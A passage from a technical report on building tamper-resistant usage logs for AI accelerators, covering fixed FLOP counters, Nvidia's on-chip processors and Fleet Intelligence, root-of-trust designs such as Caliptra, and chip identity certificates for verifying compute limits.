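On the other hand, nobody can repair a fixed counter after manufacture. If its designer counted 2,048 operations per instruction instead of 4,096, each chip would record half its work for as long as it ran. Once someone noticed, the verifier could double the figures. But if the error affected only FP8 instructions and the circuit combined all formats in one total, nobody could recover the correct figure from the log. This is the best reason to keep a separate register for each format.

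A fixed counter can keep up with new number formats that the hardware supports directly, because a tensor core needs new circuits for them. Such a format therefore arrives with a new chip, whose counter can include it. Programmers can also combine existing instructions in new ways, for example by building one high-precision multiplication out of several low-precision ones. A fixed counter would record the low-precision operations, which the hardware actually performed, though a regulator might want a different figure.

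Neither kind of counter can separate out the repeated calculations that the Commission lets providers omit. One option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is to limit the ratio of hardware FLOP, which include the repeats, to model FLOP, which exclude them. Either counter is still much more informative than a record of chip-hours, because AI chip utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, according to the report.

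### Fixed counts with replaceable rules

Most changes the meter might need would be to the conversion from raw counts to FLOP, so a hybrid could use a fixed circuit for the counts and a replaceable table for the conversion. Suppose that in ten minutes the invented accelerator completes 4 × 10^13 BF16 instructions of 4,096 operations each and 2 × 10^13 FP8 instructions of 8,192 operations each. The total is 3.28 × 10^17 if every operation counts equally, or 2.46 × 10^17 if FP8 operations count half. A log that contained both instruction counts would let the verifier calculate either total, and recalculate old entries if the rules changed.

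If the verifier does the conversion, the chip doesn't need the table. There are still two reasons to put it there. A company may not want to disclose its mix of number formats, which would reveal something about how it trains. The chip may also have to act on the total. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes FLOP caps, where hardware would intervene once computing went over a limit.

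A table on the chip would need a signature, and the parties would have to agree on who could change it. Petrie and Aarne describe an update system in which a device accepts a change only if a set number of named parties have signed it. Changing a parameter within an agreed range could take fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. For example, six governments might let any four of them set the weight of an FP8 operation to anything between 0.5 and 1, but require five signatures for new firmware. Each log entry would have to name the version of the table that produced it.

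*IPU* (2023) describes a tiny processor placed beside a part of the chip, where it can read up to 32 signals. Engineers choose the signals when they design the chip, but they can write new programs to analyse them later. This would make a meter easier to adapt to new rules. But the analysis program would be part of the trusted computing base, so a cautious verifier would still want the raw counts.

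### How long a new meter would take

Ansari recommends reusing existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where companies cooperate, and guarantee processors later for international agreements. There are few alternatives in the near term because new hardware would take years to develop and spread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide enough use, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total.

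The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because Onni Aarne co-wrote both *Part II* and the 2024 CNAS report behind Ansari's figures. Petrie and Aarne call their design time a rough estimate, since Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules. They also assume the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent pace, and slower growth would lengthen their displacement time. By their figures, if chipmakers started in January 2027, the new hardware would displace older chips sometime between late 2030 and late 2034.

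Adding a guarantee processor to existing machines could be quicker than adding a fixed counter. Petrie and Aarne favour modifying or replacing the network card, and think deployment could take 2 to 4 years if the parts fit together easily. Designing the processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. A fixed counter is a far simpler circuit, but it has to be on the accelerator's die, so it would have to wait for a new generation of chips.

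## Which parts of today's GPUs handle usage data before it is reported?

Until new chips include a fixed counter, a usage log has to get its numbers from the GPUs already in data centres. Today those readings pass mostly through software on the host, which the owner can change. The GPU also contains several small processors whose firmware the owner can't rewrite, and one of them could do the logging. But outsiders know little about how these processors work, and Nvidia switches off the profiling counters in the mode that best shields the chip from its host.

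### From the counter to the dashboard

Suppose an H100's tensor cores are active for half of a given second, and the chip's counters record this. Nvidia's *Architecture*, part of the documentation for the Fleet Intelligence monitoring service, shows how readings get from the counters to an operator.

| Stage | Where it is | What it does | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter circuits | GPU | Count cycles | Nobody, after manufacture |
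| GPU System Processor | GPU | Manages the chip on the driver's instructions | Nvidia, which signs its firmware |
| Driver | Host | Controls the GPU for the operating system | The owner |
| NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) | Host | Makes readings available to other programs | The owner |
| DCGM | Host | Supplies averages, such as 50% tensor activity | The owner |
| Monitoring agent | Host | Stores readings and sends them on | The owner |
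| Dashboard | Nvidia's cloud | Displays them | Nvidia |

The GPU System Processor was added to Nvidia's diagram. The original shows the GPU as a single box, so it doesn't show which on-chip processor, if any, reads the counters.

Four pieces of host software handle the figure of 50% before it leaves the machine, and an owner with administrator rights could alter it in any of them. On clusters that use Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many servers, the agent fetches its readings from DCGM at a network address that the administrator sets. The owner could point the agent at a program that invents readings instead. The agent also keeps a database on the host. Nvidia's instructions for shrinking that database rely on the administrator being able to write to it, so the administrator could presumably also edit a reading before the agent exports it.

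### The processors inside the GPU

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced together what happens on the chip. Nvidia names the relevant processors in diagrams but leaves their functions largely undocumented, and their firmware is closed, so the team studied the traffic going in and out. Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver, the part of the driver with full operating-system privileges, so they added code to record its exchanges with the chip. For closed software, they substituted modified libraries to see which functions it called. They then compared their observations with Nvidia's patents, papers and talks.

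They describe three security-relevant processors on the H100, all small microcontrollers:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) sets up the GPU and manages its resources. The kernel driver is the only host software that communicates with it.
- SEC2, also called the Secure Processor, checks signed commands and wipes memory. The evidence suggests that it also switches the GPU into confidential mode, Nvidia's setting for confidential computing, and produces attestation reports. It can decrypt data but can't encrypt it.

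Some servers add an external root of trust, a separate security chip made by Microchip. An Nvidia engineer gave the boot order for these parts on the company's developer forum: external root of trust, FSP, GSP, SEC2. Gu and colleagues filled in much of the detail:

1. The external chip, if there is one, and code fixed in the FSP's own circuits both check the FSP's firmware.
2. The driver puts the GSP's firmware in ordinary system memory and sends the FSP its address, hashes and signatures.
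3. The FSP copies a first piece of that firmware onto the GPU, verifies Nvidia's signature and lets it run.
4. This first piece copies and verifies the main firmware, called the resource manager, and starts it on the GSP.
5. The GSP starts SEC2. This happens inside the chip, where the team could not observe it.

So if the logger were on the GSP, the host would supply the firmware that does the logging. An owner can't alter this firmware without failing the signature check, but can choose its version by choosing which driver package to install. The owner could therefore install a version from before logging existed, unless the chip refuses old versions or the verifier requires an attestation of a particular one.

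The order may already be changing. In the driver's code, Gu and colleagues found signs that on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, SEC2 can also start the GSP. Nvidia's accounts also differ on which processor handles attestation. A company talk assigned it to the FSP, while the patents assign it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues think this doesn't affect security, because users of confidential computing have to trust both processors anyway. It would matter somewhat for a usage log, because an auditor has to know which processor's firmware to examine and which processor can use the signing key.

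### What the host can read and change

The host reads and writes the GPU's control registers through a 16-megabyte window of addresses. To find out how much of this window is accessible, Gu and colleagues read all of it four bytes at a time (about 4.2 million reads), first with confidential mode off and then with it on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
| --- | --- | --- |
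| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

About 333,000 fields returned a non-zero value in ordinary mode, against 1,042 in confidential mode, where a hardware filter returns zero for most reads. But a zero could come from a register that the filter hides, one that doesn't exist, or one that contains zero. The test also covered only reading, not writing. Public documents don't explain what the 1,042 exposed fields are for, so Gu and colleagues asked Nvidia to explain them. The scan doesn't show whether any of them affects a usage counter.

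The ordinary mode is the bigger worry for a logger because, according to Gu and colleagues, it lets administrators on the host freely read and change the GPU's control and status registers. If those include the registers that choose which events to count, an owner could falsify the count before any firmware on the chip reads it. The large share of errors suggests that "freely" may be too strong, since some of the addresses that gave errors could be protected registers rather than empty ones. To find out, a designer would have to ask Nvidia or test the particular registers.

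The driver and the GSP exchange commands and replies through queues in memory that the host can also reach. Gu and colleagues identified the meaning of 1,588 types of command from Nvidia's development kit and examined what an attacker on the host would see. With confidential mode on, the contents of each command and reply were encrypted, but the information around them was still readable, including sequence numbers, message lengths and pointers to the next message.

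The queues are easy to find because the table listing their memory pages has its own address as its first entry. An attacker can search memory for a page that begins with its own address. By changing the pointers, the attacker might then make the GSP skip commands, repeat them, or process them out of order, but still couldn't alter their contents.

A logger on the GSP should therefore read the counters on its own timer rather than wait for the driver to request a reading, because the host might remove the request. The firmware should also put a serial number inside the signed part of each entry. If entry 73 goes missing, the verifier sees a jump from 72 to 74, whatever the host did to the queue.

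The existing encryption can't replace a signature, because the driver and the GSP protect their messages with shared keys, and the driver could use them to forge a reply that looks as if it came from the GSP. This doesn't matter in ordinary confidential computing, where the driver runs inside a customer's protected virtual machine and the aim is to guard against the server's owner. But an AI company that trains on its own servers is both customer and owner, so the GSP's readings need a signature from a private key that never leaves the chip.

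### Confidential mode disables the profiling counters

Confidential mode keeps the host away from most registers, which would seem to make it the natural setting for a logger. However, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Nvidia disables the performance counters on both Hopper and Blackwell when the mode is fully on. The counters could reveal what a customer's program is doing. For the same reason, the GPU shuts off a standard test connection and gives only anonymous health information to the server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use remotely.

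The same restriction applies to Nvidia's developer tools. According to Nvidia's operations guide, firewalls block the Nsight Systems profiler in confidential mode. The company's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* also rule out Nsight profiling in Protected PCIe mode, which protects Hopper servers with eight GPUs.

Nertney and Mandakolathur discuss the counters as a developer tool and don't mention DCGM. But DCGM can't collect its activity figures while a developer tool is profiling the GPU, which suggests both use the same hardware. Tensor activity, the most useful signal for estimating FLOP, is therefore probably unavailable in full confidential mode.

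There is also a development setting, CC-DevTools, which keeps the encryption but makes the counters readable again. The attestation report shows when it is on. The combinations are awkward for anyone who wants both a usage count and proof of the firmware:

| GPU and setting | Profiling counters | Firmware attestation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, confidential mode off | Available | Not offered by Fleet Intelligence |
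| Blackwell, confidential mode off | Available | Offered by Fleet Intelligence |
| Either, confidential mode fully on | Disabled | Part of confidential computing |
| Either, CC-DevTools | Available | Part of confidential computing, with the setting shown |

A regulator could in principle require CC-DevTools, but customers would lose the protection that Nvidia disabled the counters to provide. It would be better to keep one coarse total running in confidential mode and let only on-chip firmware read it, because a ten-minute total reveals far less about a program than counters that a profiler can read continuously.

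How hard this would be depends on what "disabled" means. If the circuits keep counting and the GPU only blocks access to them, new firmware might be enough. If the hardware stops them, Nvidia would have to change the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the counters as disabled in one sentence and access to them as "unblocked" in another, so it's unclear which is the case.

### What Fleet Intelligence signs

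Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing Nvidia has to a system that reports GPU use to an outside party. Customers install an agent on each host, and it sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia (2026), the agent monitors each GPU's power, temperature, clocks, utilisation, memory and errors. The published list of readings doesn't include tensor activity. "Utilisation" in Nvidia's standard tools normally means the share of time that any program was running on the GPU, which would be a poor basis for estimating FLOP.

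The service also checks that a GPU is genuine and has the expected firmware. According to Nvidia's launch post, the agent obtains firmware measurements from the GPU, signed with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust. It sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

Only Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, support the check. According to an Nvidia installation guide, it applies only to systems that are not in confidential mode, and Hopper GPUs get monitoring without it. The host's administrator can turn the check off in a configuration file, which also sets the interval between checks. Nvidia's default is 24 hours and its minimum is five minutes.

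These descriptions mention a signature on the evidence about the firmware but none on the usage values. The agent takes those values from its database on the host and sends them over an ordinary web connection. Encrypting that connection would protect the values only in transit.

An owner could modify the agent to halve every utilisation figure. The agent's source code is public, which lets customers check what it collects but also makes this change easy. The GPU would still pass its integrity check, because the check covers the GPU, not the agent. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a dashboard that shows the result of the check under one tab and graphs of usage under another. The operator would therefore see a genuine pass on one tab and false graphs on the other.

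None of this is a fault in a tool for keeping a data centre healthy, because an operator has no reason to falsify the data on its own dashboard. Nvidia first announced the software as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI computing. Nvidia says the requirement is meant to combat smuggling and diversion by letting customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US office that enforces export controls. The company said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

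The announcement does not mention measuring FLOP. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that it came in the same month as new American rules on remote access to chips, which require export licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. An executive at one Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the firm would adopt the tool if this helped customers get approval. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, also concerns location. Its original text would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying where they are.

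A location check can help catch a smuggler, who has to hide where a chip is, but not an owner who understates a training run on chips that are where the export licence says they should be. A compulsory agent could still be useful to a later logging scheme, since it would give many foreign data centres a working channel for sending data to Nvidia. If the chip signed its usage entries before the agent received them, the agent could deliver them without anyone having to trust it.

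### Three places for a logger

The trusted computing base shrinks as the logger moves from the host onto the chip. The next table assumes a signed log of readings from the existing counters on a Hopper GPU. In the two on-chip designs, SEC2 signs the log, which would require new firmware from Nvidia.

| Must it work correctly for the number to be true? | Logger on the host | Logger on the GSP | Logger on SEC2 |
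| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter circuits and their settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| External root of trust, if present, and FSP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GSP firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it starts SEC2 or carries the count |
| SEC2 firmware | Only if it signs | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia's control of its firmware-signing keys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driver, NVML and DCGM | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring agent | Yes | No | No |
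| Host operating system and administrator | Yes | No, if the host can't change the counters | No, if the host can't change the counters |

Recording usage on the host needs no new hardware or GPU firmware, and a cooperative company could start right away. But anyone with administrator rights can set the reported usage to any value, even if the GPU then signs it.

A verifier could try to protect the logger by running it in a confidential virtual machine, which the processor isolates from the rest of the host. The verifier would then have to approve all the software inside, including the driver, and trust the processor's own protections. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions of these protections. If the GPU also ran in full confidential mode, the logger would have no profiling counters to read.

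If the GSP signs the log, each entry is signed on the chip before the host handles it, so the driver, DCGM and the agent only relay it. Since the GSP's firmware comes with the driver, Nvidia might be able to add logging to existing GPUs in a software release. That assumes the GSP can read the right counters and Nvidia can keep the host from changing them, but public documents don't make either clear.

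The drawback is that the GSP's firmware also manages the whole GPU and accepts commands from a driver that the owner controls. A bug in the code for an unrelated command could let the driver reach the logger's memory and alter the total. An auditor would have to examine the whole resource manager or find convincing evidence that the logging code is isolated from the rest.

SEC2, a processor built for security, looks like a better place to sign usage logs, and it already seems to have access to the keys behind attestation. It can't encrypt the log entries, so the host could read them, but it could still sign them. However, SEC2 isn't isolated from the owner's software. Gu and colleagues found that both ordinary user programs and the kernel driver can open channels to it, whereas the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver.

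On Hopper, the GSP starts SEC2, so an auditor would want to know whether faulty GSP firmware could interfere with that step. Blackwell's alternative boot order might remove this concern, but the advantage of using SEC2 instead of the GSP also depends on how the count reaches SEC2. If the GSP still read the counters and sent SEC2 the total, SEC2 would sign whatever it received. To take the GSP out of the trusted computing base, SEC2 would need its own read-only connection to the counters, and public documents don't show whether any current Nvidia GPU has one.

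## Could a dedicated security processor do the logging?

Security processors from other companies have much the same limitation as Nvidia's SEC2. They can protect a key and sign with it, but they have no built-in way to monitor the circuits that do the arithmetic. A designer could add one in a new chip. The best arrangement is probably a small, separate metering core that reads the counters, with the existing security processor signing the core's output.

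### What a root of trust contains

Chipmakers often build the root of trust as a small, separate computer called a silicon root of trust. It can share a chip with the processors it protects or sit on its own chip.

| Part | What it does | What a usage log could use it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boot ROM | Holds the first code to run, fixed at manufacture, which checks the next piece of firmware | Keeping out unapproved logging firmware |
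| Small processor | Runs the security firmware | Writing the entries |
| Key store | Holds private keys that firmware can use but not read | Holding the key that signs the log |
| Cryptographic engines | Hash, encrypt and sign | Hashing and signing entries |
| Random-number source | Produces unpredictable numbers | Making keys and nonces |
| Restricted interface | Gives the rest of the chip its only way to send requests | Receiving readings and returning signed entries |

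Dedicated security processors are small. Caliptra is an open design for a security processor inside data-centre chips, hosted by the open-hardware group CHIPS Alliance. One version of the group's hardware specification for it sets aside 48 KiB for the boot ROM and 128 KiB each for the processor's instructions and data. The whole block should occupy less than 1 mm², compared with 814 mm² for an H100 die.

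### Four existing designs

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022, according to Microsoft. Chipmakers copy this security block into their own processors, GPUs, network cards or storage drives. Its job is narrow by design, according to the main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*. While the chip starts up, its other parts send Caliptra a hash of each piece of firmware before running it. Caliptra stores the hashes and later signs a report of them. The circuit design and firmware are open, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) released version 2.1 that October.

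Microsoft reports broad adoption of Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance has listed commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips, although a commitment doesn't show that a product has shipped. Axiado has built Caliptra into a control chip for servers. Nvidia helped found the project, but that doesn't mean any of its GPUs contain Caliptra.

OpenTitan is also open, but a fuller security chip. Google started it in 2018 with lowRISC, a British non-profit, according to EP&T's *First open-source silicon project reaches commercial availability* (2024). lowRISC's *OpenTitan® Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* describes two main versions: Earl Grey, a separate chip, and Darjeeling, a block for use inside a larger chip. OpenTitan now ships in Dell Chromebooks, and Google planned to bring it to data centres later in 2026, according to The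 Machine Herald's *OpenTitan Becomes the First Open-Source Silicon Root of Trust to Ship* (2026). An accelerator would need Darjeeling, or a separate chip with a well-protected link to the counters.

AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP), now called the AMD Secure Processor, is an Arm core inside AMD's Ryzen and EPYC processors. It starts before the main cores, checks the firmware that boots them, and manages the keys for encrypted virtual machines. The design and most of the firmware are closed, though AMD published the source code for the virtual-machine part in 2023. The PSP is the only one of the four that is clearly on accelerators already. AMD's GPUs contain one, and the company's Linux driver relies on it to check and load firmware for the chip's other small processors. That makes it the obvious place to start on AMD hardware, although researchers have broken the security of several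 generations of it.

Microsoft designed the Pluton security processor for Windows PCs, where it protects encryption keys and sign-in credentials. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm build it into some of their PC processors, and Microsoft supplies firmware updates through Windows. The design is closed, and Pluton would have to be changed considerably to work in an accelerator. But it is a useful precedent for governance because Microsoft controls the firmware of a block inside another company's chip. A regulator that didn't want the chipmaker to control the logging firmware could ask for a similar arrangement.

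### Why a signature from Caliptra wouldn't be enough

These designs were built to protect keys and check firmware, so none of them needed a connection to the arithmetic units. Caliptra gets its firmware hashes from the chip around it, and it would get usage figures the same way.

Caliptra could already sign a usage log, in a narrow sense. Its specification lets other parts of the chip use it as a signing service, so their firmware could submit the hash of a log entry. But Caliptra would sign the hash whether or not the usage total in the entry was correct.

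The specification lists a closely parallel threat, in which an attacker alters firmware measurements on their way to Caliptra or the surrounding chip sends manipulated ones. It gives a countermeasure for most other threats but leaves the entry for this one blank. This could be an oversight, since the document is a draft with several unfinished passages. Still, it is hard to see what Caliptra could do by itself about a false value when only one component supplies that value.

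### What a designer would have to add

The first addition is a protected connection from the counter to the signer. Chips already have private connections for keys. Microchip's *Cryptography Subsystem Keybus* describes one that carries keys from a random-number generator or permanent memory to the encryption circuits, where neither the processor nor its software can read them in transit. A counter connection needs a slightly different guarantee, that no other component can change or replace the count. It doesn't matter much if other components can read it.

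Caliptra's developers are working on a hardware-only system for sending keys from Caliptra to other blocks on the chip (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). Small transmitters and receivers encrypt each key in transit and tie it to the receiving block's identity and address. A meter would need to send readings in the opposite direction, from the counters to the signer. Some of the circuits might be reusable, but encryption alone wouldn't be enough, because the signer also has to detect changed or repeated readings.

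The second addition is a rule about who may submit a reading. Requests reach Caliptra through a mailbox, a 128 KiB buffer that one component at a time can lock and that only the lock holder can fill. Each request carries its sender's identity, which comes from the chip's internal wiring, so a new logging command could reject any request that didn't come from the meter. Caliptra's firmware would have to make that check, because the mailbox hardware doesn't interpret commands. If the approved component were a general-purpose processor, compromised firmware there could still send a false number under the correct identity.

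A safer design would have no command that accepts a number. The signer could read the counter's holding register itself, and other components could only fetch the latest signed entry. The general signing service and the log would also need different keys. Otherwise, the owner might get a made-up entry signed by submitting its hash as an ordinary request.

The third addition is space for state, meaning the values the logger has to remember from one entry to the next. The entries themselves can stay on the host. Caliptra already uses a method that makes this safe for firmware records, and a usage log could borrow it:

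h_n = SHA-384(h_(n−1) ‖ e_n)

Here e_n is the new entry, h_(n−1) is the previous hash, and ‖ joins the two. SHA-384 is a standard function that turns them into a new 48-byte hash, h_n. If the owner altered entry 73, h_73 and every later hash would change. The verifier recalculates the chain from the entries it receives and compares the result with the latest signed hash. One signature a day could cover all 144 ten-minute entries.

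Caliptra has 32 registers for such hashes, and its firmware lets other components add values to 27 of them. But the whole block loses its state when the chip powers off. Its permanent version counters, which prevent a return to old firmware, can't make up for this because the specification requires each to support only 64 steps. A chip that restarted daily and used one step per restart could run out in about two months.

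A logger would need to save little data. Eight 96-bit counts, one per number format, take 96 bytes. Adding a 48-byte hash, an 8-byte serial number and a 4-byte restart count brings the total to 156 bytes. Saving all this every ten minutes for five years would take about 263,000 writes. Flash memory wears out, but spreading the writes over 30 locations would keep each below 9,000, within the usual limits.

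Factories generally can't make flash on the same die as the most advanced logic, so an accelerator would need a separate memory chip to store the total. The owner could copy that chip's contents on Monday and restore them on Friday, which would erase four days of usage from the total. If the verifier had already received Thursday's entries, it would detect the rollback from the lower total. Sending entries often would therefore limit how much work an owner could hide this way.

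### On the die, in a chiplet or on the board

The security processor could be on the accelerator's die, on a chiplet (a separate piece of silicon in the same package), or on the circuit board. The further it is from the counter, the easier it is for an attacker to reach the connection between them.

| Placement | Route from counter to signer | What an attacker has to do | Protection needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
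| Accelerator die | Wires within one piece of silicon | Open the package and alter tiny wires | A dedicated read-only connection |
| Chiplet | Links inside the package | Open the package, or swap a chiplet during assembly | Authenticated readings |
| Board or plug-in card | Tracks and connectors outside the package | Insert a device between the two parts | Authenticated readings, ideally in a sealed enclosure |

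The Caliptra specification makes a similar argument about firmware. An attacker with reasonable skill can place a device on the line between a board-level root of trust and the memory it checks, so that the root of trust checks one version of the firmware while the chip receives another. Intercepting a connection inside a chip is much harder.

Petrie and Aarne also give a supply-chain reason for putting the security processor on the same die as the accelerator. The two are then made together, so nobody can divert a batch of chips before the processor is added. A separate chiplet lacks this advantage. Rambus, which sells security designs to chipmakers, warns that splitting a chip into chiplets gives attackers more places to intercept data or insert malicious circuits. The concern is sound, although Rambus has a commercial interest in raising it.

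Authentication would protect readings sent over the longer routes. The circuit beside the counter would use a secret key to compute a short code from each reading, and the signer would check that code. With only 156 bytes to send every ten minutes, the effect on speed and power use would be negligible. But the accelerator would then need a secret key and a cryptographic circuit beside the counter, which are already a good part of an on-die security processor. That weakens the case for putting the rest somewhere else.

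A plug-in card appeals mainly because it could go into existing servers. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's 72-GPU racks have spare slots in some trays, and that Nvidia lets other companies' devices read a GPU's memory directly. But that memory holds the model and its data, not the counter registers, so the card would have to infer how much computing took place. Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks these reads, which also pass through several components that a sophisticated owner might tamper with. Server-management modules on the board can already read power use, but they aren't on the main data path, so Petrie and Aarne think an attacker could fake the modules' readings more easily.

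### A separate core or a larger root of trust

Once a new accelerator has a protected connection, the metering code could run on the existing root of trust. The root of trust starts before almost everything else and already has a key and a random-number source. Reusing it would save chip area and avoid setting up a second identity for every chip at the factory.

The drawback is that more code would run beside the keys that the rest of the chip's security depends on. A bug in the code that formats the log could expose those keys, and a bug in an unrelated security command could falsify the log. Caliptra's designers kept it small partly for such reasons, but it has since grown. According to CHIPS Alliance's slides *Caliptra* (2025), version 1.0 handled identity, firmware measurement and attestation. Version 2.1 also provides general cryptographic services to other components and manages encryption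 keys for storage drives.

Any addition to Caliptra needs a new security review. NCC Group's *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023) covers the boot ROM and both stages of firmware in version 0.9, which the security firm reviewed over August and September. Adding a metering feature would require repeating part of that work for every chip that uses Caliptra, including those in storage drives that do no AI computing.

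Adding a metering command to Caliptra would also need agreement from the project's founding companies. The specification says chipmakers should adopt the reference code without modification, and SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written around the project's launch, reported that proprietary versions of the firmware were not allowed. Major technical decisions require a three-quarters vote of the four founders. If each has one vote, any two could block the command, and all four make AI accelerators that might have to include it.

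Caliptra 2.0 and later versions include a second processor for the chipmaker's own firmware, which Caliptra checks before it runs. The logger could run on this processor without changes to Caliptra's own code, and the processor's operating system can isolate it from other programs. The verifier would have to trust that isolation, because the same processor also handles start-up and device management.

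A separate metering core seems better. It could have a few kilobytes of firmware, exclusive access to the counters and no other duties. The root of trust would check the core's firmware at start-up and afterwards sign the hashes the core produced. A bug in the metering code would be much less likely to expose the chip's other keys. The root of trust would still be in the trusted computing base, since anyone who controlled it could sign a false entry. Giving the core its own key would reduce that risk, but the core would need its own signing circuit and key storage.

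The main governance proposals also favour a separate processor, but one that would do more than log usage. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short 2024 memo, called for a secure processor that would check compliance with rules such as limits on training FLOP, with performance counters as one possible input. The hope was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne developed the idea into their guarantee processor. They prefer a dedicated processor because it can be smaller and simpler than the accelerator's own control system, and because its designers could publish its design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Outsiders could then inspect it even if they distrusted the accelerator.

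Petrie and Aarne want the security processor to do much more than copy a count. Ideally, it could repeat the work of one of the 192 multiprocessors on an Nvidia Blackwell chip to check that multiprocessor's results. This would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. A usage logger only adds a few numbers every ten minutes, so it could be far smaller. Inspectors who only need a FLOP total would be better off with the smaller device because they would have less to check.

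Petrie and Aarne are open to reusing existing processors, and they consider those on the die especially promising because they have direct access to the chip's state. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processor cores, including those of the GPU System Processor. Their designs are proprietary, which makes them harder to audit, but the time saved by reusing them may be worth it for a first version of the log.

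### What Nvidia Sentry adds

In October 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced Sentry, security software that it describes as trustworthy even when the host is not. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a network card with its own processors. It monitors AI agents, which are programs that use a model and tools to carry out tasks. Sentry inspects the traffic between an agent and its model, examines the memory in which the agent runs, and can cut off an agent that breaks the rules. It keeps tamper-evident records on the card.

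This adds very little to independent monitoring of a GPU's computation. In Nvidia's reference design, the agents run on ordinary processors, and neither their memory nor their network traffic shows how many operations a GPU performed. Data-centre operators also install Sentry to control agents, whereas a usage log has to be reliable even when the operator is the adversary.

Sentry shows that Nvidia can sell a monitor that works independently of the host's software, roughly where Petrie and Aarne would like to put a guarantee processor. They favour the network card because data between servers has to pass through it and a data centre can fit a card from another manufacturer, as Amazon does in its Nvidia racks. To turn such a card into a usage logger, Nvidia would still have to give it the GPU's counter readings by a route the owner couldn't alter.

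## How does a verifier know which chip and which firmware signed an entry?

Whichever processor signs the log, the verifier receives an entry, a signature and a public key. These don't show whether the matching private key is inside chip A-0417 or on the owner's laptop. Certificates from the manufacturer can link the key to a chip, and a method called DICE can link the key to the exact firmware the chip loaded. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer for both links, and neither method shows what the firmware did after loading.

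### How a chip gets its identity

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. A manufacturer usually uses a root key to certify a few lower authorities, and one of those certifies each chip. The verifier follows this chain of certificates upwards until it reaches the root certificate. It needs its own reliable copy of the root certificate, because no higher authority vouches for the root.

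Before anyone can certify a chip, the chip needs a private key. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025) describes three basic ways to provide one.

| Where the key comes from | Who could copy it | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chip generates it | Nobody, if the chip never releases it | A poor source of randomness makes the key guessable |
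| A factory computer generates it and writes it to the chip | Factory staff, or anyone who breaks into the equipment | The factory becomes a more valuable target |
| The chip and the manufacturer both derive it from a shared secret seed | Anyone who held the seed before its destruction | The seeds have to travel safely between companies, often by courier |

Generating the key on the chip is the best choice for a usage log. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also recommends it, along with a registry of public keys that verifiers can check against ownership records. But factories have a reason to prefer the other methods, because if each chip makes its own key, the assembly line may have to wait for the certificate authority to respond. A factory that makes the keys itself can get the certificates in advance.

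According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses on each H100 during manufacturing. Their description leaves open whether the chip or a factory computer generates the key, which a verifier who distrusts Nvidia would want to know.

### What a dishonest manufacturer could do

A manufacturer could certify a key that doesn't belong to any chip. A program on an ordinary server could then sign entries showing that A-0417 was idle while the real A-0417 trained a model. Every certificate would pass the verifier's checks. Generating keys on the chip doesn't prevent this, because the manufacturer never needs the real chip's key.

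A manufacturer that kept copies of the real keys could forge entries that look exactly like genuine ones. If the verifier received both the forged and the genuine entry 73, the conflict would expose the forgery, but the owner controls what leaves the machine and could discard the genuine one. Generating the keys on the chip prevents this fraud, provided the random-number source is sound, but a manufacturer could rig that source to make the keys predictable.

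An honest manufacturer could lose control of its certificate authority. Richardson notes that anyone who steals the authority's private key can certify devices that don't exist or attach their own key to an existing device's identity. The thief may also be able to revoke the certificates of legitimate chips. An intruder might instead trick the authority into signing a false certificate, which does less lasting damage because the authority's key stays secret.

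Companies often split a root key into shares so that, for example, any three of five trusted employees can rebuild it. This protects the key from one dishonest employee, but not from a dishonest company that employs all five. Giving the shares to rival governments would help, although whoever rebuilt the key would briefly have all of it.

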